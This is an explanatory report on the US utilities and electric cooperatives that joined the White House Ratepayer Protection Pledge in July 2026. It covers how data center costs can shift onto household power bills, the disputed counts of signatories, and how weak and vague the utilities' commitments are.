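# The US utilities that joined the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July 2026

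## What is the pledge, and why were utilities asked to join it?

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary promise that the electricity demand of data centers, the warehouses of computer servers that run artificial intelligence, will not raise other customers' power bills. A ratepayer is anyone who buys electricity at rates set by a regulator or a governing board. Seven technology companies signed the pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. On 23 July, President Donald Trump announced at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Washington that a much larger group, including electric utilities, had joined them.

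The White House described that group as "more than 200 additional utilities, data center developers, cooperatives, and states" (White House, 2026, *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*), so "about 200 utilities" is a loose description. Engadget called them all companies (Moon, 2026, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). The Associated Press counted 55 utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). The news site NOTUS gave the same figure and listed 106 electric cooperatives separately (*Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*).

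Broadly, a company that signs the pledge agrees to build, bring or buy the power its data centers need, to pay for the grid upgrades they require, and to keep paying whether or not it uses the electricity. These terms suit companies that run data centers better than they suit utilities, which sell the power. The way a new data center's costs can reach household bills helps explain why the White House wanted utilities to join too.

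### How a data center's costs reach other customers

Most data centers buy their electricity from the local utility. This power comes from the same plants and over the same lines as everyone else's, as Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) note in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service primer. By 2023, companies were starting on facilities that would each draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as the city of Cleveland, according to Martin and Peskoe (2025) in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative. A customer that large may need a new power plant and new high-voltage lines and substations. The utility usually pays for these up front and recovers the money later through rates.

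A shareholder-owned utility recovers its costs through a rate case, a proceeding before a state commission. As Martin and Peskoe describe it, the utility opens its accounts and adds up its operating expenses and a return on the capital it has invested. The total is its revenue requirement, the amount it may collect from customers in a year. The utility then divides that amount among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial, based on its estimate of what each class costs to serve. Finally, it proposes a tariff, a standard set of charges and terms, for each class. The commission decides after consumer advocates, factory owners and others challenge the numbers.

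Under the principle of cost causation, each group of customers is supposed to pay what the utility spends on serving it. When one group pays for costs that another caused, the industry calls it cost shifting. To see how this can happen, suppose a hypothetical utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its average rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then asks for service that would add $200 million a year to the utility's costs, and expects to buy 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

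- If the data center pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it covers exactly the $200 million, and everyone else still pays 10 cents.
- If it gets a rate of 6 cents, it pays $150 million. The other $50 million lands on the remaining customers, whose rate rises to 10.5 cents.
- If it never opens and owes nothing, the remaining customers carry the whole $200 million and pay 12 cents.
- If it opens and pays the same average rate as everyone else, that rate falls to 9.6 cents, because the utility now spreads its old costs over more sales.

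The second case depends on how well a commission can tell what a data center costs, and Martin and Peskoe doubt that it can do so very well. Experts disagree about how to divide the cost of a shared power line, and there is no objective standard for doing it. Commissioners may also favor one class of customers, whether because residential customers vote or because a governor wants to attract large employers. The utility holds the records, and Martin and Peskoe cite a federal audit that found the power company FirstEnergy had booked lobbying expenses as legitimate costs and recovered them through rates, which no rate case had caught. Data center contracts are often confidential too, so outsiders have even less to check. After reviewing nearly 50 proceedings, Martin and Peskoe were skeptical of utilities' assurances that other customers don't pay for data centers.

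Households are also at a disadvantage in rate-setting. Large data centers can hire experts in cost allocation to present their own proposals to the regulator, as the University of Florida notes in an explainer, while regulators do not always get a good sense of what residential customers need.

The third case, in which the data center never arrives, is plausible. Lawson and colleagues report a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will come online on time. Late projects may still arrive, but developers also approach several utilities about the same project, and Martin and Peskoe warn that a single project can appear in several utilities' forecasts at once. If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, its revenue falls short of its costs, and it may have to raise rates to cover the difference.

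National evidence suggests that the fourth case has been more common so far. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research covering 2019 to 2025, summarized by Lawson and colleagues, found that prices rose mainly because of utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and to withstand storms and other hazards. Prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, though there were exceptions. That is a correlation across states, and it comes from years when many grids had spare capacity. Where spare capacity has run short, the effects look worse. Data centers appear to be one of several causes of the 2025 and 2026 price increases in PJM, the grid and wholesale market that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. A modeling study led by North Carolina State University found that data centers and cryptocurrency mines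 together could raise average US electricity costs by 6% to 29%, depending on the scenario, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

### Who approves the rates

State commission rate cases are only part of the system. Americans buy electricity from three main kinds of utility, and the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025) explains who regulates each.

| Kind of utility | Who owns it | Who approves its retail rates |
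|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | Shareholders, for profit | A state utility commission |
| Public power utility | Usually a city or other local government | Usually that local government |
| Electric cooperative | Its customers, as members | Usually the members or the board they elect |

A few organizations, such as the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, are not part of this scheme. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, whose costs are included in retail rates, but it does not set retail rates.

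The signatories include all of these kinds of utility. The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), a collection of statements from the day of the announcement, includes statements from investor-owned companies such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, as well as the Tennessee Valley Authority. In it, the head of the American Public Power Association describes the association as signing "on behalf of public power".

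How much a utility's signature means depends on whether the utility can set its own rates. A cooperative's board can usually adopt new rates for data centers itself, while an investor-owned utility must propose them to its state commission, which makes the final decision. The governor appoints the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten states.

### From the State of the Union to the EPA

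The White House had already tried a regional version of the idea in January 2026, when it reached an agreement with governors in the PJM region. The agreement was meant to bring in more than $15 billion of new power plants and have data centers pay for the plants built for them, whether or not they used them.

Trump then announced the national pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. He told Congress that he had negotiated it and that the big technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs" (WHYY, *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*). NOTUS noted that he did not say which companies had agreed. Kliger (2026), in *What Trump Did and Didn’t Say About AI*, counted three mentions of artificial intelligence in the 107-minute speech, one of which was the pledge.

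The companies taking the pledge were named on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Several are hyperscalers, meaning companies that run very large data centers. The companies sent senior people to the roundtable, including Google's president Ruth Porat and Microsoft's president Brad Smith, according to the transcript that Senate Democrats (2026) published as *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable*. Trump was frank about one purpose of the exercise, saying that data centers "need some PR help" because people think electricity prices go up when one arrives.

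He also issued a proclamation that day. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) declares in its two operative sentences that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and records that seven companies have accepted the pledge's terms. Neither sentence assigns a task to a federal agency.

The publicly known list of companies stayed at seven for four months, and then governors began to sign. On 8 July, *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (Montana Governor's Office, 2026) announced that Greg Gianforte had recently signed as "one of several governors". On 13 July, *White House to rally utilities, data centers for AI power cost pledge* (Reuters, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plans, who said the White House was preparing an event for utilities, governors and the companies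 that build and operate data centers for Big Tech. Two days later, *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (Plautz, Colman and colleagues, 2026) named Wyoming's Mark Gordon and Missouri's Mike Kehoe as further signers and said that utilities were expected to follow.

Others were also acting on the problem that month, with stronger measures than a pledge. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, for up to a year. On 21 July, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved a Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0. Despite its name, the bill would only require state regulators to consider adopting standards that make data centers pay their own way, as States Newsroom explained in *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026).

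At the EPA on 23 July, the White House said the enlarged pledge covered 80% of all power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure measures the signatories' reach, not any change in bills. Trump promised that bills would fall because companies with their own power plants would have surplus electricity to put into the grid. Twenty-three governors had signed, all Republicans. The only Republican governors who had not signed were Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont.

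### What the March pledge was missing

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which the seven companies accepted in March, commits them to "voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures with their utilities and relevant State governments". The companies need those parties to negotiate with them, but in March neither the utilities nor the state governments had promised anything.

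This gap mattered because technology companies do not set retail rates. They can offer to pay more or turn down a discount, but the utility draws up the tariff and divides the rest of its costs among its other customers, and a commission or board approves the result. In the earlier hypothetical, the data center's owner could pay every bill at the 6-cent rate and sincerely believe it was covering its costs, while households paid an extra half cent per kilowatt-hour.

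The March pledge also left out developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which build data centers and often operate them for others. When a developer is the utility's customer, a promise from the technology company that rents the space does not determine what the developer pays for power.

A White House official told Reuters that the pledge had been "so impactful that additional stakeholders also want to sign it". The next day, The Next Web instead argued in *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* that the original pledge had covered the wrong companies, and that the signatures that mattered for keeping bills flat were those of utilities and state regulators.

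EPA (2026) came close to conceding the point in its 23 July release. It said that the expansion extended the obligations to everyone whose decisions determine what a family pays, namely "the electric utilities that set rates", the developers and the states. (Investor-owned utilities propose rates rather than set them.) The two accounts are compatible, since utilities may well have been keen to sign a document that needed their signatures. But only the second explains why the invitations went to utilities, developers and governors.

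Jeff Dennis, who directs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the change made "a meaningful difference" because the pledge could now lead to progress at the institutions with the authority to enforce it. But he also saw a problem with the pledge's central idea that data centers bring their own power, because utilities disagree about whether their customers should be able to buy power on the market.

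### The election, and the utilities' own interest

The timing owed a lot to the November 2026 midterm elections. When the first seven companies signed in March, Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump, tech companies sign voluntary pledge to protect consumers*, called the event an attempt to calm voters' worries about the cost of living. Average residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). The paper attributes the rise to several pressures that differ by region, and demand is only one of them, but a voter who sees a higher bill and a new data center in the same year is unlikely to separate the causes.

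By July the anger had spread to Republican areas. Boak and Daly describe growing opposition to data centers in rural Texas, where Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, was campaigning on the issue against Greg Abbott, one of the 23 signers. Trump's speech at the EPA was largely a request for help with this opposition. "You have to convince your community," he told the executives and governors, according to *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA*, a transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026).

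Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that critics saw the event as a photo opportunity, and the guest list gave them some support. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. Spokespeople for Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland said neither had been invited, although both had taken part in the January agreement on PJM. If the campaign were only about rates, the White House would have had good reason to invite them, since data centers are already adding to the pressure on prices in the region that includes both states.

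Utilities had their own reasons to join. An investor-owned utility earns a return on what it builds, so its shareholders benefit when a large new customer needs power plants and lines. Local opposition to data centers puts that growth at risk. Signing also required little change from companies that believed they were already doing what the pledge describes. PPL Corporation, which owns several utilities, said the principles were consistent with its existing approach and pointed to its regulator-approved tariffs for large users. Indiana Michigan Power said that by signing it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking".

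## Which utilities signed, and how many were there?

About 160 utilities and electric cooperatives joined the pledge on 23 July 2026. More organizations joined after July, and by 23 November the White House listed 279 utilities and cooperatives, though that number includes trade associations and counts some companies more than once.

### The July counts

Outlets covering the announcement gave slightly different numbers. Boak and Daly attributed theirs to the White House. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted utilities and cooperatives together as "electricity sellers". An asterisk in the table marks a figure calculated from the published numbers.

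| | Boak and Daly | NOTUS | MeriTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 55 | 55 | More than 150, with cooperatives |
| Cooperatives | About 105* | 106 | Included above |
| Data center developers | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| All new companies | At least 187 | 189* | More than 179* |
| Governors | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | At least 210* | 212* | More than 202* |

Nearly 200 companies signed, and adding the governors brings the total to more than 200. Several outlets confused the two totals. Quartz (2026) and Latitude Media both counted governors among "nearly 200" new signatories, so they either had an earlier count or said governors were included in a total that excluded them. Merino (2026), in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*, avoided the problem by writing "nearly 200 stakeholders". Moon's "more than 200 companies" was too high, since NOTUS's figures give only 196 even with the seven from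 March.

The reported number of utilities grew as the news spread. A local newspaper report by Pierce described Tri-County Electric Cooperative, in Oklahoma, as one of "the first 188 utilities in America" to sign. That figure almost exactly matches the total number of new companies, so it must include the developers.

### Which utilities signed in July

The White House posted a signed copy of the pledge, but the only names at the bottom are those of the 23 governors, under the Addendum, a paragraph added in July. The only ways to confirm that a particular utility joined that day are its own announcement, a press report or a trade association's list.

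| Signatory | Main service area | Evidence from July |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor-owned** | | |
| NextEra Energy | Florida | Boak and Daly; NOTUS |
| Duke Energy | The Carolinas, Florida, parts of the Midwest | Boak and Daly |
| Southern Company | Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi | Boak and Daly |
| American Electric Power | Parts of 11 states, from Texas to Virginia | Its own statement |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | Northern and central California | Boak and Daly; NOTUS |
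| Dominion Energy | Virginia and the Carolinas | NOTUS |
| Entergy | Louisiana, Arkansas, Mississippi, Texas | NOTUS |
| Exelon | Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore, Washington | None found; listed by November |
| **Public power** | | |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Tennessee and parts of six other states | Its own statement |
| Salt River Project | The Phoenix area | American Public Power Association |
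| Santee Cooper | South Carolina | American Public Power Association |

In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the White House's collection of reactions from the day of the announcement, American Electric Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Oklahoma's OGE Energy all said they had signed. The chief executives of Duke and Southern praised the pledge but did not say their companies had signed, so the press reports matter for those two. Appearing in the collection does not prove that an organization signed. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, also has a statement there but was not among the listed signatories in November.

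Exelon may well have signed on 23 July too, but it could have joined later. Neither press report in the table names it, and the White House's collection has no statement from the company.

The American Public Power Association published its own list of public power signatories on 24 July. It has 17 names besides the association itself, four of which are associations or membership groups. The other 13 range from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which serves 10 million people, to Conway Corp, the utility of a small city in Arkansas. Two of the 13, the Florida Municipal Power Agency and the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia, mainly supply power to city utilities, which sell it to households.

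Thirteen is less than 1% of the 1,998 public power utilities, including those in US territories, covered by the American Public Power Association's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026). But most of them are small. The association says public power makes up 59% of the country's utilities but has only 15% of the customers.

The cooperatives that signed were also a minority. The country has about 830 distribution cooperatives, the local ones that deliver power to homes. In Oklahoma, nine of the state's 30 had joined by the time of Pierce's report. Tri-County's chief executive, Zac Perkins, said that signing reaffirmed principles the cooperative had followed for years.

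Some announcements made participation sound broader than it was. The Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) opens by reporting that the association had signed, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that every cooperative in the state had.

### What is on the White House list

The White House web page *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* has the fullest list of signatories and labels each one as a utility, a cooperative or a data center company. The counts below are from the page as of 23 November 2026, so they cannot show who had signed in July.

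| White House label | Entries | Subsidiaries listed beside their parent | Associations | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 72 | 12 | 2 | 58 |
| Cooperative | 207 | 0 | 8 | 199 |
| Data center | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 327 | 12 | 10 | 305 |

The data center companies include the seven that signed in March. With the 23 governors, the total is 350, which fits the White House's description of "more than 300 organizations".

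Most of the growth since July came from cooperatives, whose number rose from 106 to 207. The number of utilities rose from 55 to 72, but it is hard to tell how many of the 17 additions were new companies. American Electric Power said in July that its operating companies had signed, so the count of 55 may already have included some subsidiaries.

The White House listed parent companies and subsidiaries inconsistently. American Electric Power has eight entries, one for the parent and seven for utilities such as AEP Ohio and Kentucky Power. Southern Company has two, because Georgia Power, Mississippi Power and Alabama Power share one entry. Duke and Exelon, which each own utilities in several states, have one entry each. The only other companies with more than one entry are Minnesota's ALLETE and Arizona's UNS Energy, each with two subsidiaries listed.

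Subsidiaries file rate cases and send out bills, so a subsidiary's name is better evidence of who made the promise than its parent's name alone. But a subsidiary shouldn't count as an additional company when its parent is also listed.

Removing the subsidiaries and associations leaves 257 organizations. By ownership, these are 45 investor-owned companies, 16 public power utilities and 196 cooperatives. The White House labels three Nebraska public power districts as cooperatives, so its split is slightly different. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *2024 Utility Bundled Retail Sales* classes one of them, Butler Public Power District, as a political subdivision (a unit of local government).

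Even 257 is too high a count of the organizations that sell electricity. ITC Holdings and Georgia Transmission own transmission lines and have no household customers. Georgia System Operations runs a control center for the state's cooperatives. About 20 more entries are cooperatives that mainly supply power to other cooperatives, many of which are also on the list.

In Georgia, four organizations on the list can serve the same household. Jackson EMC, a local cooperative, delivers power that Oglethorpe Power supplies, Georgia Transmission carries and Georgia System Operations helps to dispatch. The four are separate organizations, and each can affect the household's costs. The list includes about 170 local cooperatives, roughly a fifth of the national total, not counting wholesale suppliers, Georgia Transmission or Georgia System Operations.

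The list may also contain a few clerical errors. "Central Electric Cooperative" and "Central Electric Cooperative, Inc." appear as separate entries with the same web address. They could be one cooperative listed twice, or two cooperatives, one with the wrong link.

The entries also differ greatly in size. Butler Public Power District had 6,568 customers in 2024 and sold 211,588 megawatt-hours, an average of about 24 megawatts. One 100-megawatt data center running around the clock would use about four times as much. A single data center could change everyone's rates at a utility that small, but many small signatories may never be asked to serve one.

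State legislators and state utility regulators are missing from the list, although officials described both groups as part of the pledge. The EPA said on 23 July that the expansion included state legislators, but none appears on the list or the signed document. In response to doubts about enforcement, the White House says that state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers all help set power prices, and that the pledge now has "commitments from every one of them". However, no state utility commission is listed. The governors signed, but a governor's signature does not commit a commission to approve or reject a particular rate.

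### Which large utilities are missing

The largest investor-owned utilities missing from the list of signatories are Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City and Westchester County, and Eversource, which serves much of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire. National Grid is listed only through National Grid Ventures, which is separate from the company's regulated utilities in New York and Massachusetts.

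All of these are in the Northeast, but location alone does not explain their absence, since Avangrid, which owns utilities in New York, Connecticut and Maine, joined in July. Pacific Gas and Electric, which also operates in a state with a Democratic governor, joined that month too.

The public power utilities missing from the list include the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, the country's largest city-owned utility, and San Antonio's CPS Energy. The missing cooperatives include Pedernales in Texas, the country's largest distribution cooperative. The absence of Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative is more striking because it serves part of the world's largest cluster of data centers. Dominion, the main utility in that area, did sign.

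Dairyland Power, a Wisconsin cooperative that supplies other cooperatives, supported the pledge but did not say that it had signed. Its chief executive, Brent Ridge, attended the announcement, and the cooperative said the pledge matched its position that developers should bear the costs of data center growth. Dairyland Power was not on the list in November, but several of the local cooperatives it supplies were, including Riverland Energy and MiEnergy.

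The Edison Electric Institute is in a similar position. Its *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026) noted that the association had supported the pledge since March. The institute is not on the list, although many of its members signed individually and its counterparts for public power and cooperatives are both listed.

None of this shows that any utility refused to sign. Some may not have been invited, as happened to at least two Democratic governors, or may have considered their trade association's signature sufficient. The list also seems to have gaps. The American Public Power Association named ElectriCities of North Carolina, a membership group for city utilities, as a signatory in July, but it was missing from the list in November. It may have withdrawn, but it seems at least as likely that it was left off by mistake.

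### Does the pledge really cover 80% of the country's power?

The White House said in July that the pledge protected 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby", in addition to its claim about 80% of delivered power. It didn't explain how it calculated either figure, including in its list of signatories, where both appear. The EPA repeated the 80% figure without explaining it.

The White House's numbers are plausible, and a rough calculation suggests how it might have reached them. The Edison Electric Institute says its members serve nearly 250 million Americans. Cooperatives serve 42 million, according to a figure from their national association in Pierce's report. Public power utilities serve 15% of customers, which would be about 51 million people. The three groups together serve about 343 million people, close to the whole US population, so a pledge covering 263 million would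 leave out about 80 million.

The White House does not seem to have counted everyone served by members of the national public power and cooperative associations, although both associations signed. If it had, nearly all of the 93 million people those members serve would be covered, and the 80 million people left out would have to be customers of investor-owned utilities that did not sign. That is almost a third of everyone investor-owned utilities serve, and the companies that did not sign are far too small to account for it. Consolidated Edison and Eversource together serve fewer than 20 million people.

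Counting only the utilities that signed individually gives a figure much closer to 80 million. The Tennessee Valley Authority accounts for 10 million people. If the 106 cooperatives that joined in July were of average size, they would add about 5 million, and the other public power signatories perhaps 10 million more. That leaves roughly 70 million people served by a public power utility or cooperative that had not signed. Adding the customers of Consolidated Edison and Eversource brings the number left out to somewhat under 90 million.

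So the White House probably did not count all of the associations' members. This is only an inference, and the governors' signatures make it less certain. The 23 states whose governors signed have about 120 million residents. If the White House counted all of them as covered and added the signatories' customers in other states, it could have reached a similar total.

The 80% share of power is also consistent with the figure of 263 million people, about 77% of the population. The large investor-owned companies that stayed out are mostly in the Northeast, where homes tend to use less electricity than in the South, so the signatories should have a somewhat larger share of the power than of the people.

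A more exact check would start from federal data. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes customers and sales for individual utilities, as in the EIA's *2023 Utility Bundled Retail Sales*. "Bundled" means that one company both supplies the power and delivers it. Someone could match the signatories to that table and add up their sales, but two adjustments would make a large difference:

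- **Utilities that only deliver power.** In much of Texas, companies such as Oncor and CenterPoint deliver electricity that customers buy from competing retailers. Bundled sales leave this power out, so using them alone would understate the signatories' share.
- **Power that passes through several signatories.** The Tennessee Valley Authority sells most of its power to local utilities, including Middle Tennessee Electric, which is also on the list. Counting both would include the same households twice.

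The White House gave the same two figures, 263 million and "roughly 80%", in July and November, even though about 100 more cooperatives had joined. A hundred cooperatives of average size would serve about 5 million people, or 1.5% of the population, which rounding could hide in the "roughly 80%". But the unchanged 263 million suggests that the White House did not recalculate that figure as the list grew.

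## What did the utilities promise?

The utilities most likely promised to do what they can, as utilities, to make data center companies pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. No text signed by a utility is public, so it is hard to be more exact. The pledge's five commitments are all duties of data center companies. The Addendum includes actions for other signers, but the published copy lists only governors as signers. The utilities' own statements differ about what signing meant, and most describe things the utilities were already doing.

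### The five commitments

The signed copy that the White House published opens with Trump calling on "the leading U.S. hyperscalers and AI companies" to pay the full cost of their data centers' energy, "no matter what". It then lists five things "companies" will do. The document gives utilities no tasks of their own, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Commitment | What the data center company does | What is left for the utility |
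|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Builds, brings or buys the power for its new demand and pays the full cost | Sells it that power at full cost, or connects the plants it brings |
| Delivery upgrades | Pays for all the new grid equipment its data centers require | Works out what they require, builds it and sends the bill |
| Payment whether or not it uses the power | Negotiates a separate rate with the utility and the state, then pays it regardless | Negotiates the rate and seeks approval for it |
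| Local jobs | Hires locally and sets up training programs | Nothing in particular |
| Backup power | Coordinates with grid operators and, "whenever possible", offers its backup generators in shortages | Calls on the generators, if the utility runs the grid itself |

Utilities appear in the document only once, as the other party to the rate negotiations. Although utilities are companies too, the general promise that "companies agree to protect American consumers from price hikes" does not seem to cover them. The commitments under that promise concern "their data centers", and the utilities' role is to supply data centers, not run them.

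The summary on the White House's web page about the pledge replaces "companies" with "signatories" in the commitments on power supply and local jobs, probably because of loose editing. Read literally, it would commit rural cooperatives to hiring local workers for data centers they aren't building.

Several of the commitments depend on vague phrases that utilities will often interpret themselves. For example, the power has to come from "new or otherwise additive power plants". A new gas plant clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an old plant that would otherwise have closed does, or an existing nuclear plant that used to supply other customers. When a data center buys the output of an existing plant, the plant's former customers need replacement power, and somebody has to pay for it.

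The wording on delivery upgrades is even looser. Companies agree to pay for everything their data centers require, "including adequate network upgrade costs". Network upgrades are improvements to the shared grid, which can be many miles from the data center and may also benefit a nearby town. "Adequate" could mean the whole cost or only a reasonable part of it. The White House's web page omits the word, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is. The utility's engineers usually study what a new customer needs, so their judgment affects how much the company pays.

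The commitment to pay for unused power matters a great deal to utilities because it protects them and their other customers if a project shrinks or fails. But the company only agrees to negotiate a separate rate and pay it, and the pledge sets no minimum rate. A data center that paid its bills at the 6-cent rate in the earlier hypothetical would keep this commitment but break the commitments to pay full costs. The utility could have refused to offer such a low rate, but none of the five commitments requires it to.

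### Which words did the utilities sign?

The Addendum suits a utility better. Its signers promise to "implement the principles" of the pledge "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". They say they aim to protect consumers from price hikes caused by data centers and to lower electricity costs in the long term, while building the infrastructure the country's technology industry needs.

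The published copy, which States Newsroom described as undated, doesn't make clear which text the utilities signed. They may have signed the same paragraph on separate pages, the March text, or a form of their own.

The utilities seem most likely to have agreed to the Addendum, or something close to it. The five commitments make little sense as promises by a utility, and "our respective positions" would suit a group that included both governors and power companies. The phrase is fairly weak evidence, though, since it could also refer to each governor's position in his or her own state.

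A utility can't simply take over the technology companies' obligations, although the EPA claimed that the expansion extended them to utilities. If a utility paid for a data center's grid upgrades itself, it would normally recover the money from its customers, which the pledge is supposed to prevent.

If the utilities did sign the Addendum, the strength of their promise depends on what "possible" means. On a strict reading, a utility would have to use every option it has, such as proposing a separate rate for data centers and refusing to offer discounts below cost. But suppose a developer offers to pay less than its data center costs to serve and threatens to build in the next state. Holding out for the full cost is possible, because the utility could refuse the offer. But the utility could also accept and say that it got the best price possible. The Addendum has no test for deciding between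 these readings, and an investor-owned utility that earns a return on what it builds has a reason to prefer the looser one.

### How the signatories describe their duty

The parent company American Electric Power, one of the largest signatories, gave the weakest description of the pledge. AEP (2026) wrote on 30 July that it "calls on data centers" to do the five things. The Minnesota Rural Electric Association similarly described them as commitments "for data center developers and technology companies". By this account, a utility that signs is mainly endorsing other companies' promises.

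AEP's subsidiaries used their own wording. Kentucky Power (2026) turned the five commitments into five principles, including that existing customers "should be protected" from the costs of serving large new users. None of the principles mentions companies building, bringing or buying their own power, perhaps because Kentucky Power expects to supply it. In *Appalachian Power pledges to protect customers as energy demand grows*, the company's president, Abraham (2026), wrote that "we believe" the customers creating new demand should pay for it. In these statements, both utilities gave a view on who should pay, but neither explained what it would do if a data center didn't.

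OGE Energy came closer to accepting a duty of its own. In a statement the White House collected, it reaffirmed "our commitment to protect our customers from increased costs" of serving data centers and other heavy users. Tri-County Electric Cooperative was less definite. According to Pierce, its spokeswoman said that participants pledge to "support policies and practices" that protect ratepayers from price increases. Those words do not appear in the published pledge. They could come from a form written for utilities or just as easily be her paraphrase.

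Some signatories also described a smaller payment than the one in the pledge, under which data center companies pay the "full cost" of their power. PPL (2026) said its tariffs help ensure that large users pay their "fair share" of infrastructure costs, and the Edison Electric Institute used the same phrase for what the technology companies had promised in March. The American Public Power Association said other customers should not "bear the brunt" of the costs of serving data centers, which would still allow those customers to bear some of the costs.

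The difference in wording may be unintentional, but it could matter for shared equipment. PPL's new rate in Pennsylvania requires large users to pay up front for "directly assignable upgrades", meaning equipment the utility can attribute to a particular customer. The pledge also covers network upgrades. PPL may recover the cost of those through its other charges, but an up-front payment for a customer's own substation would not by itself satisfy the pledge.

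NRECA, the national association for cooperatives, was firmer about what data centers owe. In its statement *Matheson Applauds President Trump’s Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable*, chief executive Jim Matheson insists that developers "must cover all of the costs" of their projects, including generation and transmission. The association also wants each cooperative to remain free to decide whether to serve a data center and to design its own rates. This position sets strict terms for technology companies and very few for cooperatives. By contrast, the Tennessee Valley Authority's short statement about signing mentioned only keeping energy affordable and reliable, not data centers.

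Public officials have described the utilities' promise in stronger terms. *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2026) describes all participants, including the utilities, as committing to ensure that existing customers do not bear the cost of powering new data centers. According to *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding* (McLaughlin, 2026), North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said that Duke Energy had promised the federal government not to "shift the cost of data centers onto families". Duke's spokesman, Jeff Brooks, said that data centers "must pay the costs required to serve them".

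If the utilities signed the Addendum, they promised to do what they can, but they didn't promise a particular result. In that case, Jackson's version of the promise is too strong, and AEP's is too weak because the utilities did promise to act.

### Did any utility promise something new?

Mostly not. When utilities explained how they would keep the pledge, they generally pointed to rates or principles they already had.

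Southern Company is typical. Its chief executive, Chris Womack, said he was confident in "the approach we are taking" (Yaffee, 2026, *Alabama Power signs on to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). Yaffee noted that Southern's two largest utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power, already had multiyear freezes on their base rates. More recently, on 18 June, five weeks before OGE signed, its utility, Oklahoma Gas & Electric, asked the state commission to approve a tariff for very large users (T&D World, *OG&E Floats Large-Load Tariff to Protect Customers from Data Center Demands*).

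| Signatory | What it pointed to | Status when it signed |
|---|---|---|
| AEP | Agreements that make large users pay for their connections | Already in use |
| Kentucky Power | Its large-load tariff | Already in use |
| Appalachian Power | Tariffs it had pushed for | Existing effort |
| PPL | Rates for large users in Pennsylvania and Kentucky | Approved by regulators |
| Southern Company | The approach it was taking | Existing practice |
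| OGE Energy | Its proposed large-load tariff | Waiting for a decision |
| American Public Power Association | Its members' rates and terms for large users | Adopted by many, in development at others |
| Minnesota Rural Electric Association | Cooperative principles | Long-standing |
| Tri-County Electric Cooperative | Its own principles | Long-standing |
| Duke Energy | Its Customer Protection Plus framework | Announced the same day |

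The pledge resembles what much of the industry was already doing. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed large-load tariffs (special rates and contract terms for very large users) and found that the pledge largely reflects them. The Edison Electric Institute said that investor-owned companies and their regulators had adopted what it calls fair share agreements in 24 states, with decisions pending in six more.

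Duke's Customer Protection Plus framework is the promise most likely to be new. Under it, data centers would make long-term commitments, pay for their connections and provide financial protection in case they cancel or scale back a project. But the framework may largely be a new name for existing practice, since Brooks described it as part of a "longstanding commitment".

North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, and Jackson called on Duke to put its promise into rates that the state's utilities commission could enforce. Earlier that week, McLaughlin reported, Duke Energy Carolinas had reached a proposed rate-case settlement that would require it to join a fast-track process for designing new data center rates. That could lead to a real change, but the requirement would come from the rate case, not the pledge.

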